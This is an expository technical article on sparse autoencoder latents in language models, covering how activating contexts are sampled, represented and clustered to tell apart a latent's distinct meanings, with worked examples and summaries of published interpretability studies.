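# Clustering the contexts that activate a sparse dictionary latent to find distinct meanings

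## Why one label can hide several meanings

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation vector. Researchers first tried to understand these models by studying individual units, called neurons. This works poorly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share dimensions.

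Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came into use as a remedy. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the first model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One entry of that dictionary is a latent (many papers say "feature"). For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

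$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

For latent $i$, the encoder multiplies $x$ entry by entry with that latent's row of weights, sums the products, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU). The output, $f_i(x)$, is the latent's activation strength on that token. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its activation strength and adds up the scaled directions to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the strength as how much of the latent an input uses and the direction as what the latent represents.

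Training minimises two costs at once:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of all activation strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Either way, the dictionary has many more entries than the vector, and generally fewer than 1% of these latents are active on a typical input. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines an SAE that expands the 3,584 numbers of one layer of the open model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 latents.

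An activating context is a token on which a latent has a strength above zero, together with the text around it. These contexts are the main evidence about what a latent responds to. Researchers hope that sparsity will push each latent towards a single concept, but the training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so they have to read the contexts afterwards to check.

### How a latent gets its label

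Nobody can read the contexts of 16,384 latents, let alone those of the larger dictionaries, so a second language model, the explainer, labels them. For each latent, it receives a handful of activating contexts with the active tokens marked and writes one short description. OpenAI researchers introduced this method for neurons in 2023, and it carried over to SAEs almost unchanged. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the labels on Neuronpedia, the public website where most people look up latents, are based on this method, with GPT-4o-mini as the default explainer. The explainer usually sees the contexts that activate the latent most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, uses the top ten sentences.

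One source of the single-meaning assumption is the prompt given to the explainer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt from what has become a standard pipeline. It calls for a short and concise interpretation, lets the explainer leave out uninformative examples, and adds "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." An explainer that follows these instructions can describe a latent with two meanings by naming one of them or by finding a phrase broad enough to cover both, but it can't list the two separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) criticizes description methods in general for typically giving one explanation per unit.

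The label also depends on which examples the explainer sees. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that a latent's strongest contexts are often very alike, so the explainer tends to describe whatever literal pattern they share. For that reason, its pipeline adds randomly sampled contexts to the five strongest. When Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer only the top examples for one latent, it described the latent as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. They scored each label with a test they call detection, in which another language model uses the label to tell activating texts from others. The narrow label reached an accuracy of 0.74 and the broad one 0.93.

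Wider sampling can also make a label worse. A second latent in the same appendix fires on food, often leftovers, and the label based on its top examples scored 0.89. Given examples from the whole activation range, the explainer instead wrote a label about prepositions and possession, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

Such scores may not reveal that a label covers only half of what a latent does. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in ten thousand. A test set drawn at random from ordinary text will probably contain neither, so a label that names only Socrates leads to a prediction of "does not fire" every time and gets a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. But if the two senses are equally common and the judge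 makes no mistakes, a judge using the Socrates label will classify all the non-activating texts and half of the activating ones correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75. The median detection score in their experiments was 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the text collection, so a label that misses an entire sense can score about as well as a typical label.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers separately sorted 16,384 latents and each put 45 to 51% of them in the category "well explained". They put another 43 to 46% in a category for latents that fire on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. These shares are rough because each researcher classified only about a hundred latents by hand and a classifier extended those judgements to the others, with poor agreement when checked against a reference set. The mixed category also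 combines latents that respond to nothing in particular with latents that respond to two or three definite things, and Kim and colleagues concede that polysemantic latents may need their own category.

The most active latents may be slightly harder to interpret than the rest. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a latent's label and three texts to rank by activation strength. The model got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that carry the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the others (chance would be about 17%). The gap is small, and a bad label lowers the score just as a latent with several meanings does, but the result gives no sign that the most heavily used latents are the cleanest.

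### Why sparse training does not rule it out

SAEs were supposed to remove polysemanticity. One possible reason some remains is that a latent that mixes concepts can be a more efficient code. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat an SAE as a way of sending messages. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared error of the reconstruction. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which compares each latent's direction with the true concept directions, which a theorist can assume are known. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and an even mixture of two unrelated concepts scores 0.5.

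Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens involves three concepts, tennis, umpires and cooking, and the dictionary has room for only two latents. Tennis and umpires occur together on 60 tokens, tennis alone on 30, umpires alone on 10, and cooking alone on 200. If each latent stands for one concept, the best dictionary has a latent for tennis and a latent for cooking, and it misses umpires on all 70 tokens where they appear. If the tennis latent is replaced with a merged one that fires when tennis and umpires are both present, the dictionary misses only the 30 tokens with tennis alone and the 10 with umpires alone. Training measures both the error, which falls from 70 to 40, and the number of activations, which falls from 290 to 260, so it favors the merged dictionary.

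In this three-concept setting Mencattini and colleagues derive the exact condition. Write $A$ for the concept that the best clean dictionary would leave out and $B$ for the one it would be merged with. If two latents may be active at once, merging lowers the error when

$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(B \text{ without } A),$$

or in other words when $A$ accompanies $B$ more than half the time. What counts is how often the two occur together, and correlation in the statistician's sense is not required: two independent concepts can satisfy the condition if $A$ is common enough. In ordinary text few concepts turn up on more than half of all tokens, so in practice the pairs at risk will mostly be correlated ones anyway.

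A bigger dictionary does not remove the incentive to combine two concepts in one latent, because on every token where both occur, a joint latent uses one activation and separate latents use two. The paper's general theorem holds for any dictionary size. It states that requiring cleaner latents at the same reconstruction error never lowers the number of active latents needed. This is nearly true by definition, because a restricted search never beats an unrestricted one, and for some data the number may not rise at all, so the theorem is informative mainly because of the worked case.

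Merging explains only some of the mixed lists that people see in practice. The merged latent in the example fires when both concepts are present, so all its contexts are about tennis with an umpire and there are no distinct meanings to separate. A mixed list appears only if the latent also fires on one concept without the other. Whether it does depends on the bias in the encoder equation. If the latent's weights are the sum of two perpendicular concept directions, each of length one, the weighted sum is 1 when one concept is present and 2 when both are. The latent then fires on either concept alone, though more weakly than on the pair, if its bias is above −1, and only on the pair if its bias is between −2 and −1. When it fires on either concept alone, its strongest contexts contain both concepts and its weaker ones contain only one, which is another reason to distrust a label based on only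 the strongest contexts.

The theory explains little about a latent that activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles, because the two seldom appear in the same text. Its detailed results also assume that concepts are either fully on or fully off, that their directions are at right angles, and that there are no biases. Mencattini and colleagues present these results as principles rather than as a description of trained networks, though they later audit existing interpretability measures on real SAEs. The results do establish that low error and high sparsity don't guarantee one meaning per latent.

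### What a mixed list of examples may mean

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reserves "polysemantic" for units inside a model that have several functions and "polysemous" for words that have several meanings, such as "space", which can be where astronauts walk or the gap between someone's teeth. Either property can occur without the other. The imagined latent for Socrates and Los Angeles is polysemantic, although neither name is ambiguous in the relevant way. A latent that fires on the word "space" wherever it occurs has contexts about rockets and contexts about dentistry, but it responds to one thing, a particular string of letters. Such a latent would count against the SAE in the paper's benchmark, which requires different meanings to activate different latents most strongly. That is a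 fair requirement for a dictionary as a whole, but failing it does not show that the latent has two senses.

A list of contexts that looks mixed needs further investigation, because at least four different situations can produce it. An invented latent for each shows how they differ.

A latent is polysemantic in the full sense when it fires on unrelated things, such as the names of cheeses and printer error messages. Any single description that covers both would also cover many contexts where the latent doesn't fire, so an accurate label has to list the two meanings separately.

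Another latent might fire on string instruments and on drums. The two groups are distinct but related, so "musical instruments" could describe both. Whether that label is a good one depends on how the latent responds to flutes and trumpets, which are not in the list. If it fires on them too, the groups are sub-senses of one broader sense. If it doesn't, the label is too broad and two narrower ones would be better. The choice is also partly a matter of taste. Zhang and Wang note that whether something counts as one concept depends on how finely one has decided to divide concepts.

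A third latent fires whenever a writer corrects a figure, as in "not 40 but 45". Its contexts come from match reports, pharmacy leaflets and municipal budgets. Sorting them by subject gives three groups, but treating these as three meanings would be a false split, because the latent has one meaning that occurs in many topics. Spelling patterns also produce false splits. Kim and colleagues describe a real latent that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford", which share only their first three letters. The "buffer" latent may be another case, because every word that seemed to give it extra meanings begins with "buff".

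Finally, a latent's contexts might form a continuous range, and its label should then describe the whole range. For example, a latent might fire on mentions of a person's age, from newborns to centenarians. Sorting these contexts would yield groups for infants, teenagers and pensioners, each coherent and easy to name. But the latent also fires on mentions of people aged 9, 30 and 50, so the boundaries between groups depend on the sorting method.

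Telling these situations apart for a given latent takes five steps. The investigator first collects both weak and strong activating contexts, so that rarer or fainter senses can appear. The investigator then represents each context as a vector or a distribution over words, so that contexts are close together when they are alike in a way that affects the latent's activation. Next, a clustering method groups the contexts, using some rule to choose the number of groups. A language model or a person then labels each group separately, so the ban on multiple interpretations no longer does harm. PRISM, the method of Kopf and colleagues, follows roughly this order. Finally, the investigator tests whether the groups are separate senses, for instance by writing new texts that fit only one label and checking whether the latent fires on them.

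## Collecting the contexts on which a latent fires

If the sample of contexts leaves out one of a latent's senses, no later step can recover it. To build the sample, the investigator runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and records how strongly the latent fires on each token. A common latent may fire on tens of thousands of tokens, far more than clustering needs, so the investigator uses a rule to select a few hundred. A top-k rule keeps the k contexts where the latent fires most strongly. A threshold rule keeps contexts where it fires above a set fraction of its maximum. A percentile rule ranks the contexts by strength and takes some from each part of the ranking.

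### What each rule leaves out

Suppose a latent fires on 9,800 contexts about tennis, with strengths up to 20, and 200 about olive oil, with strengths between 4 and 8. The 100 strongest contexts will all be about tennis. A threshold of 15, which is 75% of the maximum, excludes olive oil however many contexts the investigator collects. A sample of 100 contexts spaced evenly across the whole ranking should contain about two about olive oil.

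The merged latent from the previous section has the same problem. With a bias $b$ between −1 and 0, its strength is $2+b$ when both concepts are present and $1+b$, at most half as large, when only one is. A 75% threshold would therefore remove every context that contains only one of the concepts, which are the contexts that would reveal two senses. Researchers at Anthropic have suspected something similar in real SAEs, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes their remark that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

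Paulo and colleagues wrote one label for each of more than 500 SAE latents and compared three ways of choosing the examples: the strongest contexts, a random draw from all activating contexts, and a draw from each tenth of the strength ranking. They didn't test a threshold rule. They scored each label on non-activating texts and on activating texts drawn equally from every tenth of the ranking. Labels based on the strongest contexts were the best at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the activating ones, especially the weakly activating ones. Random sampling and sampling by tenths gave very similar scores. A wider sample can make the label too broad, as happened with the food latent in the previous section, but this matters less when clustering comes before labelling, because each group gets its own label.

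Accuracy fell on contexts where the latent fired weakly, whichever rule was used. These contexts may contain senses that the label doesn't mention, or they may be partly noise. Recording each context's activation strength helps, because a cluster of only weak contexts needs more checking than one with some strong contexts.

### Two published recipes

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses an activation threshold to collect examples for neurons in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Foote ran 10,000 texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, through the model and looked for examples in which the neuron reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. The maximum came from Neuroscope, an online record of neuron activations over a much larger collection of text. Foote kept up to 100 examples per neuron, taking the first to pass the threshold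 rather than the strongest, to capture more of the variety below the maximum. Each example ends at the token where the neuron fires strongly, because later text can't affect the activation in this type of model. The run took a few hours on one GPU.

If the texts are in random order, the first 100 above the threshold are a random sample of all the texts above it. But a few websites may fill the quota if pages from the same site follow one another, so it is safer to shuffle the texts first. If the maximum comes from a larger collection, the threshold may be so high that few of the 10,000 texts reach it. With an SAE latent, which fires much less often than most neurons, there may then be almost nothing to cluster.

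PRISM selects excerpts by percentile. Kopf and colleagues applied it to neurons in two models and to SAE latents in two others. They took excerpts from the English part of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and truncated or padded each one to 512 tokens. For each neuron or latent, they ranked the excerpts by its mean activation over the excerpt and took 1,000 from the top 1%, one at every step of 0.001 percentage points.

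The difference between the percentile rule and a top-k rule depends on the size of the collection. With 100,000 excerpts, the top 1% contains exactly 1,000, so both rules select the same excerpts when k is 1,000. With ten million, the percentile rule takes about one in every hundred of the top 1%, and the weakest excerpts in the sample rank far below the thousandth strongest.

The rule also needs an adjustment for sparse latents. Percentiles should be computed only over the excerpts where the latent is active. A latent that fires 100 times in 10 million tokens is active in at most 100 of the roughly 19,500 excerpts of 512 tokens, or about 0.5%. Without the adjustment, it is inactive in nearly half of the top 1%, or more if some excerpts contain several firings. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9b, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30% fired no more than 200 times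 in 10 million tokens. Kopf and colleagues mention a restriction to positive activations only at the labelling step, so inactive excerpts may enter their clusters. This could be one reason why PRISM's labels scored worse for SAE latents than for neurons, though they don't test it.

### How far down the ranking to go

Kopf and colleagues tested whether weaker excerpts are useful by repeating their procedure on neurons in GPT-2 XL with excerpts from different parts of the ranking. Each neuron has five labels, one for each of its clusters. They scored the labels by AUC, which measures how well a label predicts firing (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a separate control, they replaced the selected excerpts with random texts and shuffled these into clusters.

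| Source of the excerpts | AUC of the best label | Mean AUC of the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (standard setting) | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Top quarter | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second quarter | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Control with random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The control scores well above 0.5 in the middle column because the best of five labels often does well by luck. The control's score is 0.68, so the bottom quarter's 0.69 is no evidence that its labels carry any information. The second and third quarters are not clearly better than the control either, since their 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.08 on each side and overlap with the control's. The numbers look more like a single drop below the top quarter, with little difference among the lower three, than like the positive correlation between activation strength and label quality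 that Kopf and colleagues describe.

PRISM writes each label from the 20 strongest excerpts in a cluster, so the weaker excerpts affect the grouping but have little effect on the labels that the AUC tests. The result is therefore weak evidence that an investigator can widen the sample from the top 1% to the top 25% without harming the labels. It also concerns neurons, which have some activation on practically every text. An SAE latent is inactive on most excerpts, so the lower three quarters of its ranking would be all zeros, and the top quarter would be mostly zeros.

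Kopf and colleagues also checked how far activation falls within the top 1%. For each neuron they divided the activation at the 99th percentile by the maximum. In layers 0 and 20 of GPT-2 XL no neuron had a ratio below 0.15, and in layer 40 none had a ratio below 0.05. They take this as reassurance that the sample contains few excerpts with negligible activation. Still, a neuron with a ratio of 0.15 has excerpts in its sample at less than a sixth of the maximum, far below Foote's cut-off of 75%. (The comparison is loose, because PRISM averages over the excerpt and Foote looks at one token.)

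Some of these weaker excerpts form meaningful groups. For one SAE latent in GPT-2 small, PRISM labelled one cluster as names containing "ib" and another as IBM and cystic fibrosis. The first has a mean activation of 4.55 and an AUC of 0.89. The second has a mean activation of only 2.95 but an AUC of 0.99. Kopf and colleagues chose this latent as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is.

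### How many contexts a rare sense needs

Suppose a sense makes up a share $p$ of the contexts that the sampling rule can select, and the investigator draws $n$ of them independently. The chance that the sample includes the sense at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a sense makes up 2% of contexts, a random sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including it, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. A 95% chance requires 149 contexts.

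However, a single context will look like an outlier, or the clustering method will add it to the nearest group. If a recognizable group needs at least five examples, a sample of 149 is too small, because it contains an average of three examples of a sense with a 2% share. For a 95% chance of at least five, the investigator needs 456 contexts. Foote's cap of 100 examples yields about two examples of such a sense, while PRISM's 1,000 excerpts yield about 20, as many as its labelling step uses per cluster. A 2% share is realistic, at least for neurons, since Foote describes a neuron whose main behaviour outnumbers a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1.

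The share $p$ is a share of the contexts that the rule can select. In the earlier example, olive oil makes up 2% of all contexts but 0% of those above the 75% threshold, so a sample drawn from above the threshold will never include it, however large the sample is. The formula also assumes independent draws, which is often false for real texts.

### Copies, averages and excerpt length

Web text contains many near-duplicates, such as licence notices, cookie banners and product pages that differ only in the product's name. They produce nearly the same activation, so they rank next to each other, and if that activation is high they can take up much of a top-k sample. If 40 of 100 contexts are copies of one notice, the sample has only 61 distinct contexts, and its chance of including the 2% sense falls from 87% to 71%. The copies also form a tight cluster, which looks like a sense but may be just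 one text. Removing texts that share long runs of words, and taking at most one context per document, prevents most of these problems.

Natural texts can cause a similar problem even when they aren't copies. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, listed the ten most activating sentences for each of the 768 neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model. For a collection of questions from Quora, the 7,680 places on these lists contained only 4,551 different sentences. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. The 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places. A top-k sample can therefore reflect which sentences are unusual more than what the neuron responds to.

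PRISM's averaging introduces a different bias. If a latent fires once with strength 10 in a 512-token excerpt, its mean is about 0.02. If it fires with strength 1 on 30 tokens in another excerpt of the same length, its mean is about 0.06. Ranking by the mean puts the second excerpt higher, although its strongest firing is only a tenth as strong. This favors senses that recur throughout a text, such as a writing style or a common grammatical word, over senses tied to a single name or phrase. Ranking by the strongest token has the opposite bias. For a latent that may have senses of both kinds, an investigator can rank by both measures and combine the samples. Padding also lowers the mean for short texts unless the average excludes it.

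The length of the text affects whether a latent fires. When Paulo and colleagues fed Gemma 2 9b texts of 256 tokens, 15% of the 131,000 latents never fired in 10 million tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the length the SAE was trained on, only 5% never fired. For the explainer, they used shorter excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active token at any position. They expect these excerpts to fail for latents that depend on longer stretches of text. For example, a latent that fires on a closing bracket because of something 200 tokens earlier would seem to fire on brackets in general.

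If the latent fires on only one token in a 512-token excerpt, nearly all of the excerpt is irrelevant, and a method that compares whole excerpts will tend to sort them by topic. An investigator can run the model on long texts but compare only a shorter stretch of each, ending at the active token, as long as the full text stays available for checking.

### The choice of corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues also gave the best-known warning about relying on a single corpus. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT are about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they describe historical events and begin with a date. In a collection of novels, they describe characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could label the neuron confidently, but the label would have nothing in common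 with those suggested by the other two.

To find out whether this was typical, two annotators looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions in BERT's activation space, and in 29 random sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across the four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

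This doesn't establish that the average neuron has 2.5 senses, because random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons, at 82%. Much of the coherence must therefore come from BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences with the highest activations in any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another. Every neuron in this layer also has some activation on every sentence, so each corpus yields a top ten even if nothing in it activates the neuron strongly. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of the top tens from two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus had a lower activation than every top sentence from the other. SAE latents are less affected by this problem because they are usually inactive on irrelevant text, but anyone comparing corpora should still compare activation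 strengths and not just ranks.

For SAE latents, the evidence comes from label scores. Paulo and colleagues found that these scores change little whether or not the texts come from the SAE's own training data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested about 250 latents per model, from one SAE for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, on the Pile (a large mixed collection), C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. The average detection score on Pythia varied little between corpora, from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual latents changed from corpus to corpus. Only 15% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia, and 41% on Apertus, reflected stable differences between latents, and anything below 50% counts as poor. Agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. This is compatible with Paulo and colleagues' result, because the corpus can greatly change an individual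 latent's score while barely changing the average.

Random sampling causes part of this instability. When the same study kept the corpus fixed and drew the activating examples at random five times, the stable share was 18% on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. Changing the corpus also changes the sample, so chance may explain much of the disagreement between corpora. The samples were also small, at 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus. Of 300 candidate latents in Pythia, 258 fired at least once on the Pile and 215 on Wikipedia.

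Clusters also depend on which contexts are sampled, although the study did no clustering. It is sensible to draw several samples and trust only the clusters that recur. Comparing the wording of the labels is not enough, because in the study the labels stayed similar across conditions even when their scores changed substantially.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora, and for rare senses it is hard to see an alternative. But pooling the corpora before clustering can create false splits. In their study, a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from, using only BERT's representation of it. A clustering method can pick up the same differences. The latent that fires on corrected figures would then yield one group from the football site and another from the pharmacy leaflets, even though the meaning is the same in both.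 Each context in a pooled sample therefore needs a tag for its source. If a group comes from a single corpus, the investigator can look for texts of the same kind in other sources and check whether the latent fires on them too.

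## Representing the contexts: embeddings, model activations and topic models

A clustering method needs a measure of how alike any two contexts are, and that measure depends on how the investigator represents them. Most methods turn each context into a vector and compare two vectors $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is one minus this number.

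A good representation should place two contexts close together if the latent fires on both for the same reason. For the invented latent that fires on corrected figures ("not 40 but 45"), it would group the match reports, pharmacy leaflets and municipal budgets together.

### Sentence embeddings from a separate model

The easiest way to represent the contexts is to embed them with a separate model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. In PRISM, Kopf and colleagues use gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct to turn each 512-token excerpt into a single vector. Such embeddings work for any language model under study, and they place "low pay" near "poor wages" even though the phrases share no words.

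The drawback is that the vector doesn't depend on the latent. Suppose two latents fire on the same 1,000 excerpts, one because of the dates in them and the other because of the quotation marks. PRISM would sort the excerpts into the same clusters for both. It puts brackets around the most active tokens only after clustering, in the prompt for the labelling model.

An excerpt's subject usually affects its embedding more than a small detail of its wording. In a simple model, each embedding is the sum of a vector of length 3 for the subject and a vector of length 1 for the construction on which the latent fires, and the vectors for all subjects and constructions are at right angles to one another. Two excerpts with the same construction but different subjects then have a cosine similarity of 0.1, while two with the same subject but different constructions have a similarity of 0.9. Clustering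 would therefore wrongly split the contexts of the corrected-figures latent by subject. It can just as easily merge distinct senses. If a latent fires on two unrelated constructions, both in football reports, all its contexts have a similarity of at least 0.9 and look like one sense.

The lengths in this example are invented, but *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar failure with real embeddings. The study grouped documents along a chosen axis of interest by comparing which SAE latents were active. Ordinary embeddings failed to find similar groupings and sorted the documents by semantic content instead, as did embeddings from Instructor-Large, a model that accepts an instruction about the embedding's purpose. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment used whole documents rather than the contexts of one latent, but it gives little reason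 to expect that a better instruction would solve the problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also compares texts by the overlap of their active latents, which can serve as a separate check on clusters.

It is unclear how much PRISM's clusters depend on its embedding model. Kopf and colleagues varied the number of clusters and the language models that write and test the labels, but kept the same embedding model in both experiments. Repeating the clustering with a second embedding model takes little extra work. Disagreement between the two results would be a clear warning of a false split, though agreement would not rule one out, since both models may group contexts by subject.

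Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use an external embedding model to embed descriptions of the contexts instead of the contexts themselves. In their method, which they tested on neurons, a language model reads the most strongly activating texts and writes a long explanation that keeps every plausible cue. The method then splits the explanation into fragments that each state one condition that evidence could refute. The embedding model turns these fragments into vectors, and a clustering method groups them. A single neuron might have one group of fragments about causation and another about prepositions.

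This can avoid sorting by subject, because a fragment such as "a number that replaces an earlier number" applies equally to football and pharmacy. But the result depends on the explainer. If it misses a condition, no fragment exists for that condition, and if it lists an irrelevant cue, that cue may form its own group. Group size is also a count of fragments, so it doesn't show how many contexts belong to a sense. Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons may have more senses, but the explainer may also have written longer lists for them.

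### The model's activation at the firing token

The language model under study also produces a vector for every token, and the investigator can use the one at the token where the latent fires. For an SAE latent, this vector is the encoder's input $x$, so it contains everything that can affect the latent's activation strength. The investigator already had to compute it to find the contexts, so using it takes no further work. In a left-to-right model, the vector combines information about the token with information from the text before it.

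For many latents, this vector contains information that the latent doesn't respond to. For example, one latent fires on the word "space" wherever it occurs. The model has to distinguish the space between stars from the space between teeth to continue the text, so its activation vectors for the two are likely to differ. Clustering these vectors would produce two separate groups, even though the latent fires on both meanings alike.

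The decoder equation shows why this is a general problem. If 60 latents are active on a token, the latent under study contributes only one of the 60 terms in the approximation of $x$. The similarity between two activation vectors therefore depends mostly on the other latents. Some of these may help explain why the latent under study fired, but many will represent the text's subject or style, or the token's position in the sentence.

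Cosine similarity can also be high between the vectors of unrelated contexts. Many SAEs read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews findings that a few of its coordinates, called outlier dimensions, have values much larger than the others, and that the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in a similar direction, which researchers call anisotropy. If one coordinate is 5 in every context and the remaining coordinates form a vector of length 1, two contexts with nothing else in common have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96. Real differences between contexts then change the similarity only slightly, and a distance threshold that works for one layer may put every context into a single cluster in another.

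Subtracting the average vector of the sample removes any value that all the contexts share, and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation stops one coordinate from dominating. Deleting the outlier dimensions is riskier. The *Primer* cites experiments in which removing them made models significantly worse at their tasks, which suggests that these dimensions carry useful information.

### Weighting the activation by the unit's input weights

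Foote proposes a way to keep only the part of the activation that matters to one unit. The method starts from the unit's pre-activation, its value before a function such as ReLU. With input vector $h$, input weights $w$ and bias $b$, this is

$$z = w\cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b.$$

The weight-filtered embedding, which Foote calls a neuron embedding, is the list of products before anyone adds them up:

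$$e = w\odot h = (w_1h_1,\; w_2h_2,\;\dots,\; w_dh_d).$$

The embedding splits $w\cdot h$, the latent's pre-activation without the bias, into $d$ contributions, one per coordinate. For an SAE latent, $w$ is the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. A coordinate with zero weight contributes nothing, however large its value.

Two contexts can produce the same total from different coordinates. The hope is that different senses do this, so that their vectors of contributions form separate clusters. Foote also argues that the method is less likely to introduce outside structure, because everything in it comes from the model. This is an advantage over a sentence embedding, which is computed without the unit's weights.

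The filter is gentler than the word suggests. The dot product of two filtered embeddings, for contexts with activation vectors $a$ and $b$, is

$$\sum_j w_j^2\,a_jb_j.$$

Squaring the weights removes their signs, so a coordinate that lowers the unit's activation in both contexts makes them look as similar as one that raises it. A coordinate drops out only if its weight is close to zero, so a lot of irrelevant information remains when a unit has many moderate weights.

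Foote compared filtered and unfiltered activations for all neurons in GPT-2 small, using the same clustering method on both. The table gives the typical cosine distances, which the paper calls medians in one place and averages in another.

| Representation | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the neuron's layer | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Weight-filtered embedding | 0.21 | 0.73 |

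Filtering made the clusters tighter and moved them further apart. Foote concludes that filtered clusters should contain fewer errors and reports an informal impression that they do. But tighter clusters can still group the wrong contexts, and because each row measures distance in its own space, comparing rows doesn't establish which representation groups contexts correctly. A filter that relies on fewer coordinates can also make clusters look tighter through geometry alone. Cosines between random vectors are more widely spread when the vectors have few effective dimensions, so a clustering method finds more close pairs and more distant ones. Filtering with another neuron's weights, or with the same weights in shuffled order, would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect, but Foote reports no such control.

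The evidence is also almost entirely about neurons. Foote's only test with SAE latents uses a toy network that recognizes handwritten digits, with 512 latents computed from the activations of 64 neurons. It is an open question whether the improvement carries over to the latents of a language model.

### How the result depends on the choice of axes

A weight-filtered embedding has one entry per coordinate, so it changes if the same vectors are described with different axes. Foote does not discuss this. The following example is an illustrative calculation, not one from a published source.

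Suppose a unit has weights $(1,1,0)$ and no bias, and two contexts have activation vectors $(2,0,5)$ and $(0,2,5)$. Their cosine similarity is 25/29, or 0.86, almost entirely because of the third coordinate, which has no effect on the unit. Filtering removes that coordinate and leaves $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. These have a cosine similarity of 0, so the unit seems to fire on the two contexts for unrelated reasons.

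Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees changes the vectors' coordinates but not their lengths or the angles between them.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 1, 0) | (√2, 0, 0) |
| First context | (2, 0, 5) | (√2, −√2, 5) |
| Second context | (0, 2, 5) | (√2, √2, 5) |
| Pre-activation in each context | 2 | 2 |
| Raw cosine similarity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Filtered first context | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
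| Filtered second context | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Filtered cosine similarity | 0 | 1 |

The unit behaves identically in both columns, but the filtered embedding suggests two senses in one column and one sense in the other. For any unit, one can rotate the axes until its weights lie along a single axis. Every filtered embedding then has only one nonzero entry, and all contexts with a positive weighted sum have a similarity of exactly 1.

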